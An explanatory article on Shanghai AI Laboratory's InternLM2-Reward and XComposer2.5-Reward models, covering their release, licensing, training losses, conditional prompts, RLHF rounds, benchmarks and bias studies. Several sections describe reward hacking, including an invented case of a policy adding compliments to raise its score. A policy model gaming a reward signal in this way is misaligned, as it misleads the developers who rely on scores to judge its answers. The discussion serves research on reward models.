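# InternLM2-Reward and InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward: Shanghai AI Laboratory's open reward models

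## What are these reward models, and what exactly was released?

InternLM2-Reward and InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward are reward models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute in China. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots to give the kind of answer people prefer. InternLM, the laboratory's language-model team, released InternLM2-Reward for text in mid-2024, in sizes of 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns). InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, or XComposer2.5-Reward for short, followed in January 2025. It has 7 billion parameters and scores answers about images and videos as well as text.

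Both sets of models have open weights, so anyone can download the finished parameters and run them. A company that publishes a chatbot can easily keep its reward model private, since users never interact with it directly. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces the multimodal model, which handles several kinds of input, and cites the scarcity of public multimodal reward models as a reason for building it.

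### Where a reward model fits in

A chatbot such as InternLM2-Chat, the laboratory's assistant of early 2024, is trained in several stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text by training on a very large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, then teaches it to imitate example answers. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes using 10 million instruction examples at this stage. Imitation is limited because for many requests nobody can write down the one right answer, or a rule for recognising it. But a person who sees two answers can often tell which is better.

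Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on those comparisons. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, with one labelled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected) by human annotators or another AI system. The reward model learns from many such pairs to give the chosen response the higher score, and then stands in for the annotators. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly scored answers more likely. Both of the laboratory's projects used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each adjustment to keep training stable. Cai and colleagues used about 200,000 queries in this process, which helps explain why a model has to score the answers instead of people.

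The policy learns to score highly on the reward model, which only approximates what people want. If annotators happened to favour longer answers, for example, the reward model might reward length for its own sake, and the policy would learn to pad. Earning high scores through flaws in the reward model rather than through better answers is called reward hacking. Cai and colleagues name it as one of the two main problems of RLHF in practice, and they expect it to get worse as policies grow more capable. The other problem is conflict between preferences, as when the most helpful answer to a question is also a risky one.

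XTuner's *Reward Model 介绍*, a documentation page for the InternLM team's open training toolkit, describes two uses for a reward model besides reinforcement learning. One is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers to one prompt and the user keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In the sample code InternLM published with the 20B model, InternLM2-Chat-7B writes ten versions of an article on the artificial intelligence revolution, the reward model ranks them, and the program prints the highest-ranked one. This requires no training, but the language model has to generate ten times as much text.

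Finally, developers can use a reward model to score existing training examples and remove the poor ones, or to label preference pairs in place of people. They can use those pairs for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Zang and colleagues tried their multimodal model in all three roles. They used it to train a chat model (XComposer2.5-Chat) with PPO, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to find noisy samples in image and video training data.

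A flaw in the reward model can do harm in each of these roles, but most of all in PPO, because the policy can drift over hundreds of updates towards answers that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N can only choose among N answers from an unchanged model.

All four models are discriminative reward models, meaning they output a number directly. To build the text models, Cai and colleagues took an SFT model, replaced its output layer with one that produces a single value, and read the score off a special token at the end of the conversation. A generative reward model instead writes its judgement in words. The InternLM2 report uses a judge of this kind for testing, but not for training. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, a language model writes a short explanation and then gives a mark from 1 to 10. Producing only a number takes less computation, which matters when PPO needs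 hundreds of thousands of scores, but it gives readers no reasons to check or dispute.

### From two scores to a probability

A single score means little. Developers usually give scores a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response:

P = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

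Here r1 and r2 are the scores of the two responses, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88.

InternLM's model card (documentation page) for the 20B model includes example scores for two replies to a user who greets the model and asks "What's your name?" The reply that gives the name InternLM2 and offers help scores 0.77, and the reply "I have no idea" scores −2.22. The difference is 2.99, so under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater would prefer the first reply is sigmoid(2.99), or about 95%.

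Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to annotators' choices. For each preference pair, the program computes P, the probability that the current scores give to the chosen response. Training then tries to reduce −log P, which is called the Bradley-Terry loss. If an annotator had chosen the friendly reply in the example, the loss would be about 0.05 and the pair would barely change the model. If the annotator had chosen "I have no idea", the loss would be about 3.04 and training would push the two scores strongly towards each other. InternLM2-Reward uses a modified form of this loss that gives easy pairs less weight and keeps scores between −5 and 5.

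The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both would not change the probability. Comparing scores across prompts is therefore risky, and comparing them across models is riskier still. In the example on the card for XComposer2.5-Reward, InternLM asks for the strengths and weaknesses of a car in a photograph. The reply that identifies a Mercedes-Benz G-Class scores 5.76 and the one that identifies a Ferrari scores −2.84, a gap of 8.6 points and a probability above 0.999. A score of 5.76 is outside the range in which training keeps the text models' scores, so the two sets do not share a scale. The 0.95 above also does not mean that 95 people in 100 would agree, because the modified loss puts little pressure on the model to get the probability right for a pair this easy. It is safer to rely on the order of the two scores than on the probability.

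### The release record

The InternLM2 report appeared in March 2024, with contributors from Shanghai AI Laboratory, SenseTime, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University. It described the reward model at some length, and the team released its chat models from before and after RLHF, but the reward models came three months later. InternLM (2024) uploaded the 20B model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, on 28 June, a day after the two smaller ones. The team renamed the smaller models on 15 July, and InternLM's card for the whole series gives 19 July as the release date of all three. Both the June upload date and the July release date are in use.

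| Model | Parameters | Starts from | Input | First public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 1.8 billion | InternLM2-Chat-1.8B-SFT | Text | 27 June 2024 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | InternLM2-Chat-7B-SFT | Text | 27 June 2024 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20 billion | InternLM2-Chat-20B-SFT | Text | 28 June 2024 |
| XComposer2.5-Reward | 7 billion | InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | Text, images, video | January 2025 |

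The multimodal paper went online in January 2025 and appeared that July in the Findings volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual conference in Vienna. InternLM added the evaluation code in April 2025 and the training code in May.

InternLM released the text model in three sizes, hoping to help research on scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its performance. Nearly all the published work on these laws that a newcomer will find concerns language models that write text, and a reward model need not follow the same curve. The three models come from one team and were each trained on 2.4 million preference pairs, which makes them a reasonable starting point, though they provide only three data points and differ in more than size. Their starting models had different amounts of pre-training, between 2.0 and 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words)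 according to Cai and colleagues, so a difference in scores between the 1.8B and the 20B model is not purely an effect of size.

It is less clear whether these are the same reward models used to train InternLM2-Chat. InternLM states on the model card that it used the model in InternLM2-Chat's RLHF training. But XTuner's documentation describes the downloadable models as trained with XTuner, while Cai and colleagues report using a different in-house framework, InternEvo, for RLHF. They also updated the reward model over three rounds of RLHF, so there was more than one version, but the release includes only one per size. The June 2024 weights may be the last of those versions or may have been retrained with the same recipe. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to rank answers, but it does to a researcher who wants to reconstruct how RLHF changed InternLM2-Chat. InternLM released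 the 20B SFT model so that outsiders could study the influence of RLHF. With the models from before and after RLHF and the reward model used in that training, researchers could look for reward hacking directly. If the released reward model is a retrained copy, their findings would be weaker evidence about the original run.

### What is open and what is not

The code is under the Apache-2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. The weights have separate terms. Academic researchers may use them freely. For companies, the English text of InternLM's model card allows free commercial use but then links to an application form for a commercial licence. The Chinese text says more clearly that a company may apply for free authorisation, so companies should assume that they have to apply. The card for XComposer2.5-Reward has the same English terms, but the separate licence file that InternLM uploaded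 with the weights is empty.

The models can be run with a few lines of Python, using the team's functions to score one conversation, compare two, or rank a list. The *Reward Models* page in the documentation for LMDeploy, an open package that serves language models, lists all three text models as supported. Most outside use seems to involve the smallest. InternLM's collection page on Hugging Face at one point showed about 81,400 downloads for the 1.8B model, 290 for the 7B and 210 for the 20B, although a single automated pipeline can produce a count as high as the first.

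A laboratory with its own preference pairs could also train a reward model with the InternLM2 method, because XTuner includes its loss function. XTuner has techniques that save memory, such as packing the chosen and rejected responses into one sequence so that the shorter one needs no padding.

It could not train InternLM2-Reward itself, because the 2.4 million preference pairs are missing. The report and the model cards list the fields that the pairs cover, from dialogue and poetry to coding and mathematics, and mention that people labelled some and AI systems produced others. They give no download link, list of source datasets or split between human and synthetic labels. In *Great reward model, what dataset did you use to train?*, a Hugging Face user, zolicsaki, asked the team about the data. The user had noticed that the model did very well on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website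 where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote, and wondered whether it had been trained on them. The InternLM team replied that it had used a portion of that dataset after cleaning and filtering it, which included removing toxic and unsafe material. The reply did not give the size of the portion or a link to the filtered version.

High agreement with Chatbot Arena votes is poor evidence that InternLM2-Reward generalises, since some of those votes were in its training data. Without the full list of training sources, nobody outside the team can rule out the same overlap for other tests. InternLM was somewhat more open about the data for its multimodal model, XComposer2.5-Reward. In May 2025 it released MMIF-23k, which it described as a portion of that model's training data.

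The conditional system prompts are missing too. These are instructions placed before the conversation that tell the reward model which kind of preference to apply, so that one model can judge a poem by one standard and a proof by another. InternLM2-Reward was trained with these prompts. Cai and colleagues treat them as central to their method and report that the reward model was clearly more accurate with them than without. Yet the appendix of their report prints the prompts for several benchmarks in full but none of the conditional ones. The model cards don't include them either, and the sample code runs without them. InternLM also left them out when it tested the released models on RewardBench, a public benchmark, to keep the comparison with other reward models fair.

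## How was InternLM2-Reward trained, and what did it do for InternLM2-Chat?

Cai and colleagues designed their training method, Conditional Online RLHF (COOL RLHF), to address conflicting preferences and reward hacking, two problems they saw in RLHF. "Conditional" refers to the reward model's system prompts, and "online" refers to repeated rounds of training in which the team used the policy's answers to find and fix flaws in the reward model.

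### One reward model for conflicting preferences

The conflict appears in an example from Anthropic's public preference data, where a user asks for a singer's home address. One response refuses and the other supplies an address. The annotator chose the refusal, but the second response is better if judged on helpfulness alone. A reward model that learns from both kinds of judgement, without anything to distinguish them, has to compromise between them.

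Developers had usually dealt with this by training separate reward models for different preferences, as Meta did for LLaMA 2, its open language model from 2023. Each extra model takes up memory and slows reinforcement learning, so Cai and colleagues trained one model and placed a different system prompt before the conversation for each kind of preference. They expected this to work because the reward model starts from an SFT model, which has already learned to follow instructions. During reinforcement learning, the pipeline adds the prompt for the query's domain just before the reward model scores the answer. The policy never receives this prompt. The report does not explain how the pipeline decides which domain a query belongs to, which matters for requests that fit two domains or none.

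The 2.4 million preference pairs are in English and Chinese, some labelled by people and some by AI systems. They cover dialogue, article writing, poetry, summarisation, coding, mathematics and formatted output. The collection was large for its time, though not the largest. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA 2's developers used about 2.9 million pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained their own reward models on only 80,000.

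Some labels in any such collection are wrong. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), several of whom also co-wrote the InternLM2 report, cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. They also trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data. On average, the models scored the rejected response higher in about a quarter of the pairs they had been trained on.

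### A loss that discounts easy pairs

At the other extreme, some pairs are so easy that a model can get them right for the wrong reasons. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the 10% of the data with the clearest preferences, the training loss fell quickly but the loss on held-out data rose. They concluded that the model was learning surface patterns.

Cai and colleagues wanted to stop a large number of easy pairs from dominating training. They adapted focal loss, a technique from computer vision that gives hard examples more weight, and multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer:

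L_ranking = −(1 − 2 max(0, P − ½))² log P

P is again the probability that the current scores give to the chosen response. If P is 0.5 or less, the model ranks the pair wrongly or is undecided, and the factor is 1. As P rises above 0.5, the factor falls towards zero. The team's default exponent is 2, and a higher one would reduce the weight of easy pairs more steeply.

| P | Bradley-Terry loss | Factor | Focal ranking loss |
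|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.64 | 0.327 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.25 | 0.072 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

One pair at P = 0.3 contributes as much to the ordinary loss as about 11 pairs at P = 0.9, and as much to the focal version as about 286. The effect on training is smaller than this increase suggests, because the size of an update depends on the slope of the loss, which at P = 0.9 falls to about 12% of its ordinary value.

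The weakness of this design is that it treats mislabelled pairs as hard ones. If the reward model has learned the right preference, it gives the wrongly labelled "chosen" response a low P, so the pair keeps its full weight while easy, correct pairs lose theirs. Wang and colleagues found that the fifth of the data with the least support from their ten models made a reward model worse. Reversing those labels improved it, but the focal ranking loss has no comparable correction.

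The InternLM2 report doesn't compare the focal loss with the ordinary one, but Liu and colleagues did. They trained Google's Gemma-2-27B on their 80,000 pairs with eight different losses and tested the results on RewardBench. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored highest, at 93.8, and InternLM2's focal loss scored 93.4. The focal loss was slightly ahead on difficult chat (91.5 against 91.4) and reasoning (96.5 against 96.1), and behind on ordinary chat (93.9 against 95.8), which is roughly what one would expect from a loss that gives less weight to easy pairs. The test isn't conclusive, because Cai and colleagues designed the loss for a dataset 30 times larger, but it gives no reason to think the focal loss explains much of InternLM2-Reward's performance.

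Later papers differ on the loss. *AdaJudge* (2026) trains a reward model with a similar focal term, while *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives the plain Bradley-Terry loss as the standard recipe. The reward models in *Human-AI Curation Synergy* also use the plain loss. They were trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs and lead seven benchmarks, so better data seems to have mattered more than a more complex loss.

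### Keeping the scores in range

Since the Bradley-Terry loss only compares scores, two training runs can produce reward models that rank answers identically but score them on quite different scales. That is a nuisance in PPO, where the developer balances the reward against other terms and would have to adjust the balance for every new reward model. The InternLM2 team expected to update its reward model repeatedly, so it added a penalty on each score x:

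L_penalty = −(log(x + 5) + log(5 − x))

The penalty is lowest at zero and rises without limit as the score approaches 5 or −5. Its weight in the total loss is only 0.02, so it has little effect over most of the range. Raising a score from 0 to 4 adds about 0.02 to the loss, and raising it from 0 to 4.99 adds about 0.11. The ranking loss therefore largely determines the order of the answers, while the penalty keeps the scores centered around zero and limits their spread.

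The team trained for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, and lowered the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.000005 during training. Conversations could be up to 8,192 tokens long. Each batch held 16,384 tokens in total instead of a fixed number of pairs, so it could contain one pair of very long conversations or many pairs of short ones, with little computation wasted on padding.

### What the conditional prompts added

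To test the system prompts, Cai and colleagues trained the 7B reward model on the same data mixture with and without them, then measured how often each version scored the right response higher on six public test sets. They also give results for UltraRM-13B, another open reward model.

| Test set | Without prompts | With prompts | Gain | UltraRM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful (base) | 73.26 | 75.10 | 1.84 | 75.02 |
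| Anthropic, helpful (online) | 64.45 | 66.98 | 2.53 | 65.34 |
| Anthropic, harmless | 72.48 | 73.19 | 0.71 | 37.02 |
| OpenAI summaries | 68.25 | 75.37 | 7.12 | 74.48 |
| Stanford SHP (Reddit replies) | 69.24 | 75.76 | 6.52 | 74.36 |
| PRM800K (mathematics) | 72.11 | 77.18 | 5.07 | 48.77 |

The prompts helped on every test set, by about four points on average. It is a little surprising that they helped least on the three test sets for helpfulness and harmlessness, since this was the team's leading example of a conflict. The conflict is real, as UltraRM scored 37.02 on harmlessness, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tended to prefer the response that annotators considered more harmful. But InternLM's model already reached 72.48 without any conditional prompt, so training on both kinds of data seems to have resolved most of the conflict.

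The large gains came on summaries, Reddit replies and mathematics, where the standard for a good answer is specific to the task. A good Reddit reply might be short and funny, while a good step in a proof only has to be correct. The prompts may work mainly by indicating which task's standard applies. That is still useful, but it requires the right prompt for the task, and people who download the released weights don't get any of the prompts. The report gives no repeated runs, so the gain of 0.71 could be noise, though the gains of five to seven points are much less likely to be.

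### Three rounds of repair

PPO pushes the policy towards answers with very high scores, and the preference data may contain few such answers. According to Wang and colleagues, one of the two main weaknesses of reward models is that they are often inaccurate outside the distribution of their training data.

Cai and colleagues therefore ran three rounds of RLHF and updated the reward model in two ways, which they call the fast path and the slow path.

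The fast path deals with specific reward hacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that the policy learns to end answers with a compliment to the user because this raises its score. By late in a round, it adds compliments everywhere, and a person reading the answers can easily spot the pattern. The team then pairs responses from early in the round, before the pattern appeared, with later ones to create preference pairs that expose it. It adds these pairs to the reward model's training data, so in the next round the reward model should no longer give higher scores for compliments.

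According to the report, 20 to 100 such pairs are enough to significantly prevent a given hack. If so, the fix needs very little data, but the report has no measurements to support the claim. It doesn't name any hack the team found, or give the frequency of any hack before and after a patch. It also doesn't show whether a patch damaged the reward model's judgement elsewhere, or whether the policy switched to a similar hack. One hundred pairs are about one in 24,000 of the full dataset, so their effect depends a lot on how the team mixed them into training, which the report doesn't describe.

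The claim seems somewhat plausible because a hack is by definition a case where the reward model scores the worse answer higher, so a pair that exposes it has a P below 0.5 and keeps its full weight in the focal ranking loss. The pattern is also probably simple, since the team spotted it so easily. I expect the method to do much less against subtle hacks, such as confident errors in a field the reader doesn't know, because somebody has to notice the problem before anyone can write the pairs.

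The slow path was meant to improve the reward model more generally. The team collected responses from the SFT model and from early and late stages of PPO, paired them, and had professional annotators choose the better one. This gave the reward model examples of the high-scoring answers it would have to judge. Human labelling takes time, so each round used whatever labels had arrived when it began, and these might include none for the newest policy's responses. The fast path was then the only protection against new behaviour.

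Wang and colleagues tried to avoid some of this labelling. They used meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to new data, so that a reward model could keep distinguishing between answers as the policy changed. They report consistent improvement over three to four rounds on Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's summaries. Neither team compared its approach with the other's.

### Training the chat model

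Cai and colleagues ran PPO with two models besides the policy and the reward model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the policy receives a small penalty for drifting away from it. The critic estimates how much reward to expect, and each answer's actual reward is compared with that estimate. Only the policy and the critic change during training.

All four models were the same size, so the 20B chat model required about 80 billion parameters in use at once. A second reward model would have brought the total to 100 billion, which is the practical argument for handling every preference with one reward model.

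The policy and the reference model both began as copies of the SFT model. The team initialised the critic from the reward model, without its output layer, and trained it alone for 50 iterations before updating the policy. Compared with a critic initialised from the SFT model, this critic had larger errors at first. After about 20 iterations its errors were consistently lower, and the policy earned higher rewards. Those rewards come from the reward model itself, so they show that the policy optimised more effectively, but not necessarily that its answers were better.

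The main run used about 200,000 queries over about 400 iterations, roughly 500 per iteration. To keep the policy from forgetting what it had learned earlier, the team mixed in text prediction, with about half as much pre-training data as PPO data. It then released the checkpoints that did best on its validation sets.

### InternLM2-Chat before and after RLHF

InternLM trained InternLM2-Chat-20B directly from the released 20B SFT model, so comparing the two shows the effect of the whole RLHF stage. Cai and colleagues tested both versions, and the corresponding 7B pair, on five alignment benchmarks. A language model judges the answers on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which are in English, and on CompassArena and AlignBench, which are in Chinese. The fifth benchmark, IFEval, uses fixed rules to check whether an answer follows exact instructions, such as writing only in lower case or including a given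 keyword.

| Benchmark | 7B SFT | 7B after RLHF | 20B SFT | 20B after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 6.9 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| CompassArena (win rate, %) | 14.1 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| AlignBench (out of 10) | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| IFEval (accuracy, %) | 48.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

The gains on the first four benchmarks are large. The 7B model after RLHF outscores the 20B SFT model on all four, so RLHF helped more in these tests than nearly tripling the number of parameters.

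IFEval scores, however, fell after RLHF, and the 20B model's fell more than the 7B's. The 20B model scored 42.2, the lowest of any model between 13B and 20B in the report's comparison, while its SFT version had been second only to Mixtral. The report's discussion of IFEval cites the two SFT scores as evidence of a leading position and does not mention the drop. InternLM's documentation for the smaller 1.8B chat model credits online RLHF with "better instruction following". That may be true of everyday requests, but the 7B and 20B models got worse at following the exact, checkable instructions that IFEval tests.

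One possible explanation is that the reward model gave too little weight to exact constraints, even though its training data included formatted output. The policy could then have gained reward by writing fuller and more agreeable answers that sometimes broke a rule. The judges on the other four benchmarks might well have scored these answers highly. Liu and colleagues note that preference data commonly favours longer responses, and a language model acting as judge can have the same bias. Some of the gain in the table may therefore reflect preferences shared by the judges and the reward model. The report does not give answer lengths, so it is hard to say how much.

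Changes on other benchmarks were mixed. The 20B model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 66.5. Its score rose from 77.1 to 79.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.4 to 55.4 on CIBench, which tests data analysis with code. But it fell from 40.4 to 32.6 on the coding part of LongBench, a test of work with long documents, and the 7B model had a similar drop.

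These results don't isolate what the reward model contributed, because the RLHF stage also included new human labels in each round, the patches, the 200,000 queries, the additional pre-training text and the choice of the best checkpoint. A plainer reward model in the same pipeline might have produced most of the same gains, or the same fall on IFEval. The ablation of the conditional prompts isolates one feature of the reward model, but it measures only accuracy on preference pairs. The missing experiment is to run PPO against each version of the 7B reward model and compare the two resulting chat models.

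## How well does InternLM2-Reward judge text, and what have researchers learned with it?

The standard test of a reward model in 2024 was RewardBench, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI. Each item is a preference pair, and the reward model passes if it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing would earn 50%. The overall score is the average of four categories. Chat has ordinary requests where one answer is clearly better. In Chat Hard, the rejected response often reads well but answers a slightly different question. Safety checks that the model favours refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code.

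InternLM published these results on its model card:

| Category | 1.8B model | 7B model | 20B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Chat Hard | 58.1 | 66.7 | 74.1 |
| Safety | 81.8 | 88.3 | 89.4 |
| Reasoning | 87.4 | 92.8 | 95.7 |
| Overall | 80.6 | 86.6 | 89.5 |

Size helps most on Chat Hard, where the 20B model scores 16 points higher than the 1.8B, but the 20B model still makes the most errors there. It makes about 60% as many mistakes as the 1.8B on Chat Hard, compared with about a third as many on Reasoning.

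Later papers give slightly higher scores. Liu and colleagues list the 20B model at 90.2. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, calculated 90.6 for the 20B and 87.6 for the 7B from RewardBench's public results. Averaging alone can't explain the difference between 89.5 and 90.2, because the category scores differ too. Most of the gap comes from Chat Hard, which is 76.5 in the later table and 74.1 on the card. This suggests that the same model was run separately, perhaps with different software or numerical precision, but the cause is unclear.

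### Overtaken by a smaller dataset

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues at the company Skywork AI compared the 20B model with other leading models on RewardBench. It scored higher than GPT-4o (86.7) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (86.8), two general chatbots used as judges, but lower than four specialised models: a 70B judge from Salesforce (92.7), NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (92.2), the 8B ArmoRM (90.8) and a 12B Salesforce judge (90.3).

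Skywork's reward models scored 93.8 (27B) and 92.5 (8B). The 8B model ranked seventh on the public leaderboard at the time, so InternLM's 20B model was already outside the top seven about three months after its July release.

Skywork used 80,000 preference pairs, compared with InternLM's 2.4 million. Its 27B model scored lower than InternLM's 20B on Chat and only 0.3 points higher on Reasoning, so its lead comes almost entirely from Chat Hard, where it scored 91.4. About 8,500 of Skywork's pairs came from OffsetBias, a dataset whose rejected responses look well formed but contain a specific error, similar to what Chat Hard tests.

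The base model doesn't seem to be the reason. When Liu and colleagues trained the same 27B model on about 700,000 public preference pairs, it scored 71.7 on Chat Hard, slightly below InternLM's 20B model. A few thousand pairs aimed at a known weakness may therefore help more than hundreds of thousands of general ones, at least on a benchmark that tests for the same weakness.

RewardBench's team warned Skywork that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the test. Liu and colleagues removed those prompts and retrained the 27B model. Its Chat Hard score fell to 89.9, but its overall score rose to 94.3, so the overlap does not explain the lead.

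### Harder tests

By 2025, top scores on RewardBench were bunched in the nineties, and researchers doubted that further gains meant much. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test. Most items have one chosen response and three rejected ones, so guessing earns 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. The six categories include factual accuracy, exact instructions (such as answering without the letter "u") and ties. In ties, several answers are equally right, and the model should score them all above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any.

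Leading models typically lost 20 points or more between the two versions, and InternLM's 20B model lost about 34. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives its score on the second version as 56.3. ArmoRM scored nearly the same as the 20B model on the first version but reached 66.5 on the second. The same paper tests the 20B model on five other benchmarks. The table compares it with Skywork's retrained 27B model of 2024 and two models from Skywork's second series, which were trained on 26 million selected pairs.

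| Benchmark | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork 27B (2024) | Skywork-V2 0.6B | Skywork-V2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.2 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 56.3 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 61.0 | 63.6 | 65.3 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness (checkable answers) | 63.0 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 83.4 |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 62.9 | 69.4 | 74.5 | 86.4 |
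| RM-Bench (content against style) | 72.1 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench (difficult problems) | 64.3 | 66.5 | 67.6 | 80.0 |
| Average | 67.1 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 85.8 |

Skywork's 0.6B model beats InternLM's 20B model on every benchmark except the original RewardBench. The two were released about a year apart, and the Skywork team credits its data for the improvement. In its experiments, adding 12 million unselected preference pairs brought almost no gain, while about 290,000 selected pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters.

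The human votes in PPE Preference come from Chatbot Arena, and InternLM trained on some Chatbot Arena votes. Any advantage this gave the 20B model was small, since it scored 61.0, about the same as ArmoRM's 60.6.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model favors style over correctness, a flaw that PPO could easily exploit. Each prompt has a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, and each answer comes in several styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. On the easy track the correct answer has the more elaborate style, on the normal track the styles match, and on the hard track the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that favors length and formatting can do worse than guessing on the hard track, scoring below 50%.

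Results for InternLM's models on RM-Bench's hard track conflict. RM-Bench reports 50.7 for the 20B model and 45.1 for the 7B, with overall averages of 68.3 and 67.1. By these figures, when style and content disagree, the 20B model does about as well as guessing and the 7B picks the wrong answer more often than not. But the Skywork team reports 62.8 on the hard track for the 20B model, compared with 42.1 for Skywork's own 27B model and 55.8 for ArmoRM. It is unclear why the results differ. If the higher figure is right, resistance to style was one of the 20B model's strengths in 2024, but it would be worth rerunning the test before relying on that.

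RewardBench 2 scores are a better guide to best-of-N sampling than to PPO. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The quality of the picks correlated strongly with the RewardBench 2 score (0.87), so the 20B model, which scored 56.3, is probably a mediocre choice for best-of-N sampling today. But in PPO, reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similar chatbots, provided they came from the same model family as the policy and their training prompts resembled those used in PPO.

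### Morals, stereotypes and the wording of the prompt

Benchmarks of this kind contain little about social bias or moral judgement. Ghazaryan and Dönmez turned five existing datasets on these subjects into pairs and tested 27 models on them. They studied five of the models more closely, including InternLM's 7B model.

The 7B model had the highest accuracy of the five models on ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, at 75.1%, but the lowest on Moral Stories, at 88.0% compared with 95.1% for the best model. In one of these stories, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush. He either buys a new one or uses his partner's, and the reward model should score the first version higher. The prompt doesn't state the social norm, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

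The 7B model's first place on ETHICS mostly reflects how well it handled an odd format. That ranking depends on the part about everyday morality, where the 7B scored 72% and the others between 48% and about 60%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that about half of the pairs in this part joined unrelated texts, and that the prompt asked whether an action was acceptable but then presented the action itself as the reply. When they used only matched pairs and asked for a description of an acceptable action, all five models scored between 96% and nearly 100% on the standard questions, with the 7B in the middle of the group.

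The stereotype results changed even more. Each item in StereoSet, the dataset for this test, has a short opening and possible next sentences. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotypical sentence is that he came to the country illegally, the anti-stereotypical one is that he is a legal citizen, and the unrelated one is about a bruised knee.

The 7B model preferred the anti-stereotypical sentence in about 59% of pairs, and was the only one of the five models with a clear overall preference for it. The preference was strong for race and religion, at about 67% each, but almost absent for occupation and gender. It also chose the unrelated sentence over the stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, while the other four models chose the sentence that fitted the context in 87% to 95%. Such a model might reject relevant answers if a developer used it to pick the best of several.

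Then the researchers added one line asking the model to continue the text with one more sentence. The 7B model now chose the unrelated sentence in only about 13% of pairs, much like the others. It chose the anti-stereotypical sentence about 45% of the time, down from 59%, so it now slightly preferred the stereotype. Because one line of instruction reversed this preference, the result is weak evidence of how the model would judge a real conversation, where the user has normally asked for something. InternLM's model may be especially sensitive to such instructions because it was trained with conditional system prompts, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

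On WinoGender, which compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun, the 7B model preferred the female version in about 60% of pairs, but the score differences were tiny. Running the same inputs with a different batch size changed between 2% and 20% of decisions on this test, depending on the model, and the 7B was among the most affected.

The 20B model, which is in the wider group of 27, did worse than the 7B on Gretel, a set of 1,183 pairs of safe and unsafe responses. It chose the safe response in 71.2% of pairs, against 87.9% for the 7B, so it made more than twice as many errors. In RewardBench's Safety category, however, the 20B scores about a point higher than the 7B. Developers who want a reward model for safety training therefore have reason to test both sizes on their own data rather than assume the larger one is better.

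### POLAR, the laboratory's later approach

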